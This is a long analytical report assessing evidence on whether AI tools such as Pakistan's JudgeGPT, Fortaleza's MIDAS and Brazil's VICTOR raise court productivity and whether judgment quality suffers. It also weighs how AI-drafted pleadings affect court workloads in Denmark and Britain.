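Some increase would probably have happened without the system. Chinese courts as a whole closed 8.9% more cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court, while the number they took on grew by 10.8%. Shenzhen's rise is much larger, so the system may well have contributed. But Shenzhen's own cases can't provide a comparison group, because by late 2024 judges had used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. The rest of Guangdong could provide one. The provincial average of 483 cases per judge in 2025 includes Shenzhen, so the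 average elsewhere in Guangdong was lower. A researcher would need to know how much that lower average had risen since 2023 and which of the other courts had AI tools of their own.

### Brazil's record closures

The magazine Rest of World reports that Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has its smallest backlog since 1992 and that the country's courts raised the number of cases they closed by 75% between 2020 and 2024. Official CNJ statistics show a record 44.8 million closures in 2024, against 39.4 million new cases. *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (Nogueira, 2026) reports another record for 2025, when courts decided more cases than they received. However, the 2026 national target of deciding more cases than are filed excludes suspended cases and those at the enforcement stage (*Glossário Metas Nacionais do Poder Judiciário 2026*, 2026).

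The 75% rise is measured from 2020, when the pandemic shut courthouses. The CNJ's annual reports at the time counted about 35 million closed cases in 2019 and 28 million in 2020. By those counts, courts closed 60% more cases in 2024 than in 2020, but only a little over a quarter more than in 2019. The 75% figure may use revised data or a different measure. Much of the increase since 2020 was a return to normal, though a rise of a quarter in five years is still large.

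Rule changes also closed cases, some in bulk. In February 2024 the CNJ told courts to end tax-collection suits for less than 10,000 reais that had made no useful progress for a year, if the court had not served the debtor or found anything to seize. Courts could close these cases without deciding a dispute. This was a sensible way to remove inactive files, but it makes closures a poor measure of AI's effect on judging. The *Relatório de Gestão* (2025), a management report on the judiciary, lists other changes from the same period meant to reduce litigation. One gives officials and courts a common form for assessing claimants of a disability welfare benefit, so that the two are less likely to reach different results.

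Brazil's Supreme Court could reduce its backlog by legal means long before it had language models. Since 2007, it has been able to refuse appeals that raise no question of general importance. *Transforming Justice* (Suriani and Pacheco, 2025) describes how Brazil's higher courts handle repetitive litigation. They pick a leading case, suspend similar ones, and then require lower courts to apply the ruling to all of them. This reduces the higher court's own backlog while the suspended cases remain pending in other courts.

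Closures and backlogs can rise together, as they did in 2024 in the four national courts just below the Supreme Court. These courts, which include the STJ with its ATHOS grouping system, closed 10.4% more cases than the year before, but new cases rose by 13% and the backlog grew by 6.4%, to 934,500. Curvello (2026), in *Presidente do STJ alerta para risco de inviabilidade da Corte*, reports that by July 2026 the STJ's president, Herman Benjamin, was calling the growth in cases "very worrying". The labour courts have a milder version of the problem. They decide more cases than they receive but still have a large stock of pending cases, according to Nogueira (2026) in *Justiça do Trabalho julga mais ações do que recebe*.

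Higher spending is another possible cause. Court spending rose 12% before adjusting for inflation, from 146.5 billion reais in 2024 to a record 164 billion in 2025, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Gastos do Judiciário batem recorde e chegam a R$ 164 bilhões* (2026). Staffing explains less, at least in 2024, the year of the largest jump in closures, when courts had only about 1% more staff than in 2023.

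### When the count itself changes

Brazil's courts now send their data to a central database called DataJud, and the CNJ recalculates earlier years as it improves the method. The totals for 2023 therefore differ between its 2024 and 2025 reports. The left-hand column below gives the 2023 totals the CNJ published in 2024, taken from its summary and the news site Por Dentro de Minas. The right-hand column gives the 2023 totals calculated from the totals and annual changes in the 2025 report.

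| Brazil, 2023 | As published in 2024 | Implied by the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 35.0 million | 36.9 million |
| Closed cases | 35.0 million | 37.4 million |
| Pending at year's end | 83.8 million | 84.1 million |

The CNJ's own comparison, which uses the same method for both years, shows that closures rose 19.9% from 2023 to 2024. Taking the 2023 figure from the older report and the 2024 figure from the newer one gives an increase of 28%. The difference in method therefore adds about eight percentage points to the apparent improvement, which is more than many courts could hope to gain from software.

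Totals also don't show which cases courts closed. Another national target for 2025 was for state courts, which hold most of the country's backlog, to decide every case that had been waiting for fifteen years or more. They reached 34% of that target, and only two state courts fully met their old-case targets (CNJ, 2026). The people who had waited longest therefore gained much less than the record closures might suggest, as one would expect if judges under pressure to close more cases choose the easier ones.

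### Projects that disappeared

If AI caused the national increase, the increase must have come from tools that courts kept using. Suriani and Pacheco used the CNJ's yearly surveys of court AI projects from 2021 to 2023 to check whether each court still listed each project the following year. They first removed duplicates and entries unrelated to AI, and standardized project names that varied slightly. The number of projects grew by 238% over the period, but by the end of 2023 courts had abandoned more than 65% of those they had created. Of the 145 projects created in 2021 and 2022, half lasted at least a year, and 35% lasted the whole period.

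Those figures probably overstate the failures somewhat, because this method would count a project as abandoned if a court had completely renamed it, merged it with another or forgotten to report it. Some abandonment is also useful, since a court can learn from testing five tools and keeping the best two. Suriani and Pacheco acknowledge this but also blame poor coordination, because many courts separately build tools for the same problem. The Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) also describes many uncoordinated initiatives among 140 systems in 62 courts and judicial councils, and says the lack of coordination makes public scrutiny harder.

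A national rise in closures is hard to attribute to projects that were mostly abandoned, although a few successful ones in large courts could have had a big effect. The surveys also end just as generative AI was arriving. Only five projects were reported to use it in 2023, so the abandonment rate is weak evidence about the drafting tools that courts have adopted since.

Silva, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts*, tried to measure how effective the tools were. They interviewed sixteen judges and technology managers in federal, state, labour and higher courts, and scored each court out of 100 on five equally weighted dimensions: environment, reliability, autonomy, technical features and results. Three courts reached medium effectiveness, ten scored lower and three showed none. The scores depend on which features came up in the interviews, so they describe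 how mature a court's AI programme is, not how many cases the tools helped to close. The interviews also showed that courts measured efficiency gains unevenly, partly because many tools were still in pilots, and that some courts could not have said whether their software worked.

### What studies with a comparison group found

A better test compares people who have the tool with people doing the same work at the same time without it. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) reports a pilot of this kind with 62 clerks in Fortaleza, the capital of the Brazilian state of Ceará. The clerks carry out judges' rulings by preparing documents such as summons letters and orders to seize property. After a judge orders a summons, for example, a clerk opens the file, picks a template, fills in the names and addresses, and registers the letter. A tool called MIDAS groups rulings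 with similar wording, so a clerk with ten summons orders can choose the template once and produce all ten letters together.

For about six weeks in mid-2025, 37 clerks had access to MIDAS and 25 worked without it. A computer program randomly diverted some of the rulings from each MIDAS group to the clerks without the tool. Clerks with MIDAS produced about 10 more documents a day, an increase of 37%. The researchers estimate that the time per document fell from 16 minutes to 12. When they excluded every clerk who had ever produced more than 100 documents in a day, the gain was still 8 to 9 documents a day.

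The result is fairly convincing for this task, but the court assigned only the rulings at random, not the clerks, so the MIDAS group may have included faster workers. The basic comparison is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). However, 22 of the 37 clerks in the MIDAS group spent part of their time on ordinary work, which would make the tool look less effective than it is.

The paper also reports that, among rulings of normal priority, the median wait for a document was six days in the MIDAS group and two days in the other. The groups handled somewhat different rulings, so the tool may not have caused the difference. But similar rulings have to accumulate before they can be grouped, so parties can wait longer even when an office produces more documents a day. This is also why urgent rulings went mainly to clerks without MIDAS.

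Pierri and colleagues don't claim that MIDAS reduced the backlog. Ceará's state court ended 2025 with more than a million pending cases after receiving 692,630 new ones. Faster clerks return files to judges sooner, but if judges were already the slowest part of the process, the files will wait for the judges instead of the clerks. The researchers also could not assess the quality of the documents. The court plans a statewide trial that will also include a tool to help judges draft decisions, and will examine whether the gains reduce the backlog.

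A study from China found an effect in the same direction for another kind of tool. Lou's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (2025), examines automatic transcription of hearings and a later reform that let judges hold trials without a clerk. Like Huang's study of the US appeals courts, it uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change where a reform applied with the change where it did not. Lou found that both reforms made trials significantly more efficient without adding to the workload, and attributes this partly to faster record-keeping and better use of staff time.

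Transcription and document preparation are good places to save time because neither requires deciding who is right. The results can't be applied to drafting tools, which may save time by reducing how much the judge thinks about the case. Mehmood and colleagues' trial in Pakistan is more informative about drafting tools because it gave an AI assistant to judges.

### Whether litigants file more

A court's backlog depends on how many cases arrive as well as how many it closes, and AI makes it cheaper to bring a case. A worker who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to draft a claim, and a law firm with a thousand similar clients can produce a thousand petitions. Pierri and colleagues, citing work by Shah and Levy on US federal courts, raise the possibility that such tools increase litigation. More litigation isn't necessarily bad, since some of the extra claims will be good ones that people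 used to give up on.

Brazil's total filings don't show an obvious surge caused by AI. Litigants filed more cases in 2024 than in any earlier year, and more still in 2025. But annual growth slowed while generative AI was spreading, from 9.4% in 2023 to 6.7% in 2024 and about 3% in 2025 (an approximate figure because it compares two different reports). AI may still have increased particular types of claim, or kept growth from slowing further. The STJ's *Relatório Presidente 2024-2025* instead attributes the yearly growth in that court's appeals to the court having become a third level of review for any decision of the state and regional federal courts.

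The rise in UK employment claims is much sharper. According to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), new claims by individual workers rose 39% in the year to March 2026, and open claims rose 55%. Tribunals also finished 12% fewer of these claims than the year before, which added to the backlog. About 70,000 were open at the end of June. At the rate of the previous three months, tribunals would need almost three years to clear them, even with no new claims.

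Barry Clarke, who heads the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said in March that judges thought AI might be contributing to the growing complexity of claims, but called this view anecdotal. Clarke knew of no obvious explanation for the rise in the number of claims. Susan Walker, Clarke's counterpart in Scotland, described a large volume of correspondence from people without lawyers, who often use AI. The official statistics don't record whether a claimant used AI.

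### A 120-page pleading about a car

Longer documents could slow courts down even if the number of cases stays the same. Colliander (2026), in *120 sidor om en trasig bil*, reports Danish judges' complaints about the pleadings they now receive. Jacob Waage, the chief judge at Frederiksberg in Copenhagen, said a summary of claims in a small dispute, such as one over a defective car, should take three or four pages. Some now run to 120, with long accounts of earlier judgments and discussions of EU law and human rights. Johann Herzog, an appeal judge and board member of the Danish judges' association, sees the same trend in courts across the country. A hearing that used to take one day can now take a day and a half. In Austria, the head of the judges' association has described submissions of 400 pages.

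None of the Danish judges can prove that AI is the cause. Herzog considers it a natural explanation because law firms are investing heavily in the tools. Waage has seen pleadings in which the sender forgot to delete the chatbot's reply, including advice on what to say in court. Such pleadings show that some people use AI, but not how much it has lengthened the average pleading. Courts with electronic files could start to measure this easily by comparing the number of pages per case before and after 2023.

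Longer pleadings could take up more of a judge's time than a drafting tool saves. The hypothetical judge in the previous section needs 45 minutes per case with the tool, including 20 minutes to read the file, and can decide 10 cases a day. If longer pleadings double the reading time, each case takes 65 minutes and the judge can decide only 7 a day, fewer than the 8 possible before the court bought the tool. The court would then have more reason to raise its targets or let software summarize the pleadings.

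Extra arguments also create more work than their length suggests. Herzog points out that a court must generally examine every legal question the parties raise and give reasons on the main ones. A chatbot can add ten arguments to a pleading in a minute, but the judge needs time to establish that nine of them are irrelevant. This can also hurt the client, because a hurried judge may miss the one good argument.

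A shorter queue might attract more cases. A creditor who wouldn't sue when judgment took four years might do so if it took one, and a court that had just cleared its backlog could come under the same pressure again, with more cases to decide. This remains a conjecture for courts that use AI. The Brazilian and British figures can't be used to test it, since they don't separate claims that people filed because courts had become faster from claims they would have filed anyway.

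Some courts have started to limit what parties submit. Denmark's Supreme Court recommends no more than 10 to 20 pages, and Herzog says judges have discussed a similar recommendation for the lower courts. In Britain, joint guidance in force since June 2026 says AI-written submissions are often too long or unfocused in applications for interim relief, which dismissed workers use to seek temporary protection before a full hearing. The guidance allows tribunals to limit the documents and written arguments they consider in those applications. Such limits save judges reading time without raising anyone's target. They are hardest on people without lawyers, who may not know what to cut from a chatbot's draft.

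## Does the quality of judgments fall when judges get an AI assistant?

The first large field experiment on AI assistants for judges found no sign that the quality of judgments fell. In Pakistan's trial courts, districts where more judges had an assistant closed more cases, litigants did not appeal more often, and a language model rated the judges' later opinions slightly better than their earlier ones. But nobody compared the judgments with the case files. The estimated speed gain per judge is also so large that something besides the assistant probably explains part of it.

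### How the trial worked

Mehmood and colleagues ran the trial with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. They tested JudgeGPT, their assistant that searches Pakistani case law and writes answers with footnotes. The 1,559 judges who took part came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. They volunteered, so the results may not hold for judges who have no interest in AI. Before the trial, only about a quarter of them were familiar with any language model.

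The trial had three arms. In the largest, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the 182 judges in the control group received only the general course. The groups were uneven because the Academy wanted more judges to have both JudgeGPT and the course on using it.

The JudgeGPT course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with home assignments and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarizing and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, gave the lectures and warned the judges that general legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent were especially likely to produce invented material.

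Two lotteries assigned the judges to the arms. According to the October 2024 plan by Mehmood and colleagues, 979 judges signed up first, and a lottery decided whether each would take the course in the spring or the autumn. News of the tool then attracted 580 more volunteers, and a second lottery divided them among all three arms.

| Judges | Signed up | Course | JudgeGPT | Course began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
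| 487 | First wave | On JudgeGPT | Yes | March 2024 |
| 492 | First wave | On JudgeGPT | Yes | September 2024 |
| 218 | Second wave | On JudgeGPT | Yes | February 2025 |
| 180 | Second wave | General | Yes | February 2025 |
| 182 | Second wave | General | No | February 2025 |

The control group contains only late volunteers, who reported lighter workloads and less confidence in their legal research than early volunteers. Comparing all 1,197 trained judges with the 182 in the control group is therefore partly a comparison of early and late volunteers. For example, in the full comparison, the tool and its course raised the share of judges who say they often use generative AI by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers used only the 218 trained judges from the second wave, the increase was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

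Training had a much clearer effect on how much judges used JudgeGPT. Judges who took the tool's own course logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who had the tool but took the general course. In the control group, 55% said in the follow-up survey that they often used some form of generative AI in their work.

Use of JudgeGPT has since fallen. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 did. JudgeGPT ran on a model that was already old by then, and some judges may have moved to newer commercial chatbots. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that today's models would produce larger gains. That is plausible for speed but less certain for quality, because a judge may check a fluent draft less carefully than a clumsy one.

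### Where the 6.3% comes from

Pakistan's court statistics count closed cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers calculated the share of each district's judges who had taken the first course, in March 2024. They then examined whether closures rose more in 2024 in districts with a higher share. The median district's share was about 20%, and the estimated increase at that level is 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. At a 6.7% share, the estimated increase is 616 cases.

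This result compares districts with many early trainees to districts with few. It doesn't use the control group, because the statistics end in December 2024, two months before that group began its course. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the course, or from the enthusiasm of judges who knew that the most engaged 1% of participants would be invited to a symposium in Zurich.

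When Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial in early 2024, they listed the backlog and the rate of closing cases as secondary outcomes, to be studied if the data became available. In November 2024 they removed closing rates from the summary of what they would evaluate, according to the change log of the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials. The data did become available, and the paper openly reports the departures from the plan. Still, because closures were a secondary outcome, the result on them deserves a little more caution than one that researchers had committed to in advance as their main test.

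David Autor, an MIT economist who did not take part, considers the 6.3% credible though not overwhelming, and expects it to grow with wider use. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, quotes him. The 6.3% does seem modest for a whole district, but only a fifth of its judges had taken the course.

### A third more cases from ten chats a month

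If a fifth of the judges produced the entire 6.3% rise, each of them closed about 31.5% more cases. The paper's appendix on costs has a similar figure. Dividing the estimated effect among an average bench of 20 judges gives 462 more cases a year for each trained judge, or 38.5 a month, which is 33% more than the usual 115. That figure may be too low, because the judges didn't have the tool until March. If they closed all 462 extra cases in the nine months after the course, they closed about 51 more a month, a rise of about 45%.

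Trained judges did not report working longer. Their hours of legal research and administration did not clearly differ from the control group's, and they rated their workload and work-life balance about the same. To close a third more cases in the same hours, a judge has to spend a quarter less time on each, which would cut research and writing from 37 minutes per case to about 27.

The usage records make a saving of that size hard to explain. From March to August 2024, when only the first group and a few testers had accounts, registered users averaged about ten conversations with JudgeGPT a month. By August the average was four, and fewer than half of users logged in. At ten conversations a month, each conversation would have to save an hour and three quarters of research and writing to make room for 38.5 more cases. That estimate excludes any extra time in the courtroom.

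Some conversations may well save that much. One trial judge, who has had at least 1,000 pending cases for more than a decade, told the magazine that finding precedents used to take hours and now takes one prompt. JudgeGPT also summarizes a ten-page precedent for this judge in seconds. But about 40% of the average user's conversations were general questions about the law, and few of those could have saved hours of work.

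Judges could also have gained from the course without opening the tool, by organizing their work better or using another chatbot, and colleagues might have copied them. The researchers found no such spillovers, but they tested only judges' attitudes and stated use of AI, not closures. The 492 judges who received JudgeGPT in September 2024 probably contributed as well. The measure of exposure leaves them out, but they tended to work in the same districts as the first group because both groups came from the same list of volunteers. Some of their effect in the last months of the year would then be attributed to the first group.

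Other differences between districts could also explain the result. A lottery chose which volunteers went first, but volunteers were not randomly spread across districts. A district with many keen judges may also have had an energetic chief judge or a campaign to clear old files. The researchers allowed for the number of sitting judges and vacant posts, but they don't report a comparison between districts with equal shares of volunteers, which would have made full use of the lottery. They did find that the more exposed districts had similar caseloads and staffing to the others beforehand, and had not been improving noticeably faster.

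The year 2024 was also very unusual. Pakistan's district courts closed 1.80 million cases in 2022, 3.30 million in 2023 and 4.96 million in 2024. Increases this large probably reflect changes in record-keeping or mass clearances as well as judges' daily work. Even at 462 cases each, the 487 judges in the first group would account for only about 225,000 of the 1.65 million additional closures in 2024, so something else caused most of the national rise. It affected criminal cases most, with closures up 82% compared with 15% for civil cases. The estimated effect of JudgeGPT is also much larger for criminal cases.

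A rise like this can distort the trial's results, because its method treats the average change in a year as the normal change for every district. In 2024 the average district closed about 17,000 more cases than its average for the previous three years. The median district closes fewer than 12,000 in total, so it could have doubled its output and still appeared to grow less than normal. If the larger districts also had higher exposure, their ordinary growth would look like an effect of the tool. The checks of earlier caseloads are evidence against this, but the paper's summary statistics give reason to doubt the exposure figures themselves. The share of trained judges is listed with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. A share can't be greater than 1, so either the table is wrong or the calculation used impossible values for some districts.

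The researchers also ran a version of the analysis that uses the number of trained judges instead of their share. It again shows a rise in closures, but the estimate is much less certain and, with all the controls included, is significant only at the 10% level. It is believable that JudgeGPT and its course helped judges close more cases, but not that each judge closed a third more, at least until someone obtains closure figures for individual judges. Those figures would allow a direct comparison between the 487 volunteers who went first and the 492 who had to wait.

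The widely quoted return of $38.50 per dollar spent depends on the same figure. The calculation assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT can do the work of ten without it, and leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the tool. Mehmood and colleagues call the return a benchmark for the value of the extra capacity, not an actual saving.

### What appeal rates can and can't show

Appeals did not rise noticeably, though they might have if judges had closed more cases by deciding them carelessly. At the median level of exposure, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19.35. This drop is less than 1% of the rate and may be due to chance. It is only marginally significant before any correction for the number of outcomes tested, and it is not significant under the strictest correction, which gives a 46% probability of seeing a difference at least this large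 if there were no real effect.

However, the appeals in these statistics come almost entirely from civil cases. The average district has 460 civil appeals a year and only 10 criminal ones, although it closes more criminal cases than civil. The statistics include only appeals heard by another judge in the same district court, not challenges that go to the High Courts. Since most of the additional closures were criminal, the measure misses most of the decisions whose quality is in doubt.

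A change in the mix of cases can lower the appeal rate by itself. Suppose the average district, with 470 appeals from 29,200 closed cases, closes 1,848 more criminal cases, and defendants appeal as rarely as before. That adds about one appeal, and the rate drops from 16.1 to 15.2 per 1,000 without any improvement in the decisions. (The 16.1 is lower than 19.35 because large districts count for more in it.) This drop is several times as large as the one in the trial, so the trial's result is not evidence that litigants were more satisfied.

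The reversal rate would be a better indicator, but it isn't known yet and may not be for years, because Pakistan's appeal courts are slow too. A low rate also wouldn't necessarily mean the judgments were good, since overloaded appeal courts overturn fewer decisions, as Huang found in the United States. Many people with good grounds never appeal, because they can't afford it or can't tell from the judgment what the judge overlooked.

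### How a language model graded the opinions

The researchers also examined judgments, collecting about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted through the courses, some from before the trial and some from after. They relied on these submissions because lower-court judgments in Pakistan are not systematically available in digital form. The main comparison covers 259 judges, about one in six of those who took part.

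GPT-5-mini, a language model, compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge and chose the better one on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. Other software estimated how much of the text AI had written. The table gives the results for judges who used JudgeGPT after taking its course. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Control group | Estimated difference | Range |
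|---|---|---|---|
| Text flagged as AI-written | 15% | +8.5 points | 0 to +17 points |
| Length in words | about 1,850 | −104 | −537 to +328 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |
| Readability, in standard deviations | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Later opinion preferred | 42% | +17 points | 0 to +34 points |

Readability clearly didn't change much. For the other measures, the trial detected no decline but could easily have missed one. The paper reports no significant change in the number of legal arguments, which it measures by counting references to statutes and precedents. But the data are compatible with judges citing far fewer authorities, and a joint test of the two groups with access to JudgeGPT suggests that the tool had some effect on the count (p = 0.037). Fewer references could mean less thorough reasoning, or just that the course had made judges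 wary of citing cases they hadn't read. The count would also include invented precedents, and the paper doesn't report how often JudgeGPT produced them.

The rise in AI-written text is uncertain too. It is statistically significant on the usual test, but that test is unreliable here because, in this small sample, the lottery only weakly predicted who used JudgeGPT. A second test, designed for such cases, shows no clear effect. If the tool had let judges write a third more judgments, it would probably have left a clearer trace in their writing, unless nearly all the time saved was in research.

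In what looks like the trial's most encouraging result, the grading model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of pairs from trained judges, compared with 42% in the control group. If a group's opinions hadn't changed, the figure should be about 50%, so nearly half of the 17-point gap comes from the control group, whose opinions apparently got worse. The paper doesn't explain why judges who had only taken a general course should write worse afterwards.

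Chance is a likely reason. An appendix table on judges with follow-up data lists 265 trained judges, 5 who had the tool with the general course and only 16 in the control group. The total of 286 is far below the 1,070 who answered the survey but close to the number who supplied opinions. If these are the judges who supplied opinions, the control group's 42% comes from about 16 people, and an average over so few can easily be ten points off. The preference for trained judges' later opinions is also statistically significant only at the 10% level.

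Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked the grading model on 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which had come first. Their choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time, leaving out ties, and each other's 73.0% of the time. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the model's choice matched theirs in 75.9% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, so the model's choices partly reflect what lawyers value, and they predict one lawyer's view nearly as well as another lawyer's choices would. Random errors in such grading tend to hide real differences rather than create false ones.

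A consistent bias toward a certain style of prose would be more serious. If the grading model gives higher marks to text polished by another language model, it will favour judges who use one, even when their reasoning is no better. A check on 90 pairs can't rule this out unless it compares the lawyers' assessments with the model's separately for opinions with and without AI-written text.

The choice of opinions could have the same effect. The Academy was originally supposed to supply random samples of judgments from before and after the course, but the judges submitted the opinions themselves. Some may have sent their best work, and after weeks of practice in drafting with AI, that work may not have been typical.

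The model and the lawyers had only the judgments, so their assessments could cover whether the reasons were clear and seemed to support the result, but not whether the judge had left out a tenant's main defence or misreported what a witness said. A judgment that omits an inconvenient argument may even read better than one that addresses it. Checking whether a judgment answers the parties' main arguments requires the parties' papers.

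The evidence is even weaker for judges who had the tool without the training specific to it, because the estimated effect on quality is positive but extremely uncertain. The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without training may lower the quality of opinions, but the paper's results don't show this. The researchers also had a language model score opinions for bias against women and for appeals to Islamic authority beyond what the case required, and found no clear change in either.

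### What judges asked the assistant to do

The chat logs show more directly how judges worked. The researchers used a language model to sort conversations by what the judge seemed to want, based only on the judge's prompts. In nearly 60%, the judge wanted information, such as the time limit for an application or the meaning of a legal term. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to say and wanted the tool to write, correct or format it. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, asking JudgeGPT to decide the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts.

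In one example of this last kind, a judge asked whether an accused person should get bail in a smuggling case. In another, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business and asked how to decide the case. One brother said their late father had owned the business, and the other said their father had owned only the land. JudgeGPT could consider only the few sentences in which the judge had summarized each brother's position.

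Asking a chatbot for its view of a case doesn't prove that the judge gave up the decision. The judge may have been testing a view already formed, as many would with a colleague or a clerk. Pakistan's Supreme Court allows AI only to support judges, not to replace them, according to Daily Times' *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict* (2025). The logs don't show whether the chatbot supported or replaced the judge's own decision, because that depends on what the judge did next. In the trial's registration, Mehmood and colleagues said they could match the text of rulings with the chatbot's output for the same judge, but the paper reports no such comparison. Trials of risk scores make this easier to study, because researchers can compare each decision with the recommendation the judge saw.

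Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the tool more for improving and summarizing text and less for general legal questions. They were also more likely to make the decision first and then have JudgeGPT carry it out. According to Telkom University, training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. The total amount may still have grown, because these judges each sent about eight times as many prompts as those who took the general course. Unless the proportion fell to about an eighth, they delegated more work inappropriately.

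### Nobody counted the hearings

John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, told the magazine that the project had succeeded in dealing with more cases more quickly, but that its effect on the quality of justice was unclear. The trial measured how many cases courts closed and how judges wrote, but not how long judges listened to the parties, how many witnesses they heard, or whether people felt the judge had understood their case.

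When they registered the study, Mehmood and colleagues hoped to obtain the number of hearings per case, how long each case lasted, the share of cases dismissed and how often each side won. The paper reports none of these, so readers cannot tell whether the extra closures were full decisions, settlements or dismissals because a party failed to appear. Measured by number of closures, a district that dismissed a thousand dormant prosecutions would look as productive as one that held a thousand trials.

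The Israeli judges with lighter caseloads seem to have spent their extra time on the cases in front of them. If the Pakistani estimate is right, judges there used all the time they saved to get to cases that were still waiting. They worked the same hours and closed a third more cases, so the average party got a quarter less of the judge's time. With millions of cases pending, that may be the right choice. It does the parties no harm if judges used to spend the lost minutes searching for precedents, but the trial can't show whether they did.

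## Does sorting and batching cases by machine cost parties an individual hearing?

Brazil's top courts answer a repeated legal question once and then apply the answer to every appeal that raises it. Often the only separate decision made about such an appeal is whether it raises that question, and software now helps to make that decision. If the software misclassifies an appeal and nobody notices, the case can end without a judge considering the party's own arguments. The Supreme Federal Court says its main sorting tool is right about 90% of the time on the busiest subjects and that staff check every suggestion, but it publishes no figures on how many mistakes they catch.

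### One answer for thousands of appeals

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court hears constitutional appeals from lower courts ("extraordinary appeals") only if they raise a question of general importance. The Court gives each such question a number and a short description, together called a "theme". One of the newest in mid-2026 was Theme 1466, listed in a bulletin from TRF2, the federal appeals court for Rio de Janeiro and Espírito Santo. The theme concerns court orders to supply cannabis-based products that have a health registration, a health authorization or an import authorization. The Court chose four appeals as lead cases.

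The STJ has a similar procedure for other questions of federal law. In April 2026, according to another TRF2 bulletin, it took up the question of whether people who have won money from the government can claim a further adjustment for inflation while collecting it. The STJ suspended all appeals to it on the same question, including those still in the lower courts.

Once the top court has ruled, the lower courts handle the waiting appeals under rules in the Civil Procedure Code. If the judgment under appeal agrees with the ruling, the president or vice-president of the lower court dismisses the appeal. If it conflicts, the judges who gave the judgment reconsider it. Cases that no judge has yet decided resume, and the judge must apply the ruling.

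The lead cases get a fuller hearing than most appeals. The Code requires courts to choose cases with thorough arguments on the question, and outside groups can make submissions. Parties in the other cases must accept a result based on arguments by other people's lawyers. That is fair if their cases raise the same question. But a patient whose cannabis oil has none of the three authorizations falls outside Theme 1466 as the Court worded it. If a court puts that patient's appeal under the theme anyway, the patient may wait years for the answer to a question the appeal doesn't raise, and then lose because of that answer.

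Such a mistake is hard to undo because the Supreme Federal Court has generally treated the return of an appeal to a lower court under a theme as an administrative step that the party can't appeal. In 2019 the court sent back about 36,000 appeals, half of those it received, according to the Portulans Institute. About half of those returns were for reasons related to general importance.

### From a scanned appeal to a suggested theme

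The Court's sorting tool is called VICTOR, after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice in the 1960s who had the Court's case law summarized in short numbered statements. The Court built the tool with the University of Brasília and launched it in August 2018. According to *VICTOR*, a paper by Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues from the university (2020), the Court wanted it because about 42,000 cases arrived every six months and staff needed 22,000 hours to sort them, or 31 minutes each.

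Most cases reach the Court as scanned images, often with stamps, stains and handwritten notes. About a tenth include volumes that combine many documents without an index. The program first checks whether a file contains usable text and, if not, runs character recognition on the images. It then cleans the text, reduces words to their stems and removes very common words.

Next, the program classifies each document as the appeal itself, a judgment or order of a lower court, a motion asking the Court to admit an appeal that a lower court refused to forward, or something else. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, Silva and colleagues, 2018) tested an early version that read only about the first page of each document. It labelled 574 of 682 test documents correctly (84%), but mistook 12 of the 63 extraordinary appeals for such motions.

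The program then suggests themes for the appeal. The version in the 2020 paper covered the 28 most frequent themes and grouped the rest into one more category. For each theme, a separate classifier gives the appeal a score between 0 and 1, and the program suggests every theme that scores at least 0.5. The classifiers use how often each word appears in the file, giving more weight to words that are rarer across all files, and ignore word order. The researchers got their best results by leaving out words that appeared in fewer than 10% of the texts.

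These choices work well for typical appeals, but they remove much of what distinguishes an unusual one. The appeal of the patient without an authorization would use nearly the same words as that of a patient who has one, and the lists of common words that programmers remove usually include "not" and "without". An unusual fact, such as a forged signature, may appear in too few files to be counted. VICTOR isn't known to cover the cannabis theme, and the version the Court uses today may work differently. The Portulans Institute found no public information on how the Court has updated it.

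In the 2020 paper's test on 1,486 lawsuits, the program's score rose from 84.6% to 90.3% when it was given the other pages of a case as well as the appeal and the lower courts' decisions. This surprised the Court's own experts, who had expected the other pages to add little. The program therefore seems to recognize the type of lawsuit, partly from certificates and other attachments, as well as the party's argument. The type of lawsuit usually indicates the argument, but not when a party makes a new argument in a familiar kind of case.

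Finally, a person checks VICTOR's suggestion. In June 2025, in written answers for Coelho's master's dissertation on VICTOR, the Court said the system was fully in use. It said VICTOR suggested a theme as soon as an appeal entered the electronic system, and an analyst then checked whether the appeal fitted that theme. The university no longer works on VICTOR. By then the project had lasted almost seven years, while Brazilian courts abandoned many other AI projects within two or three.

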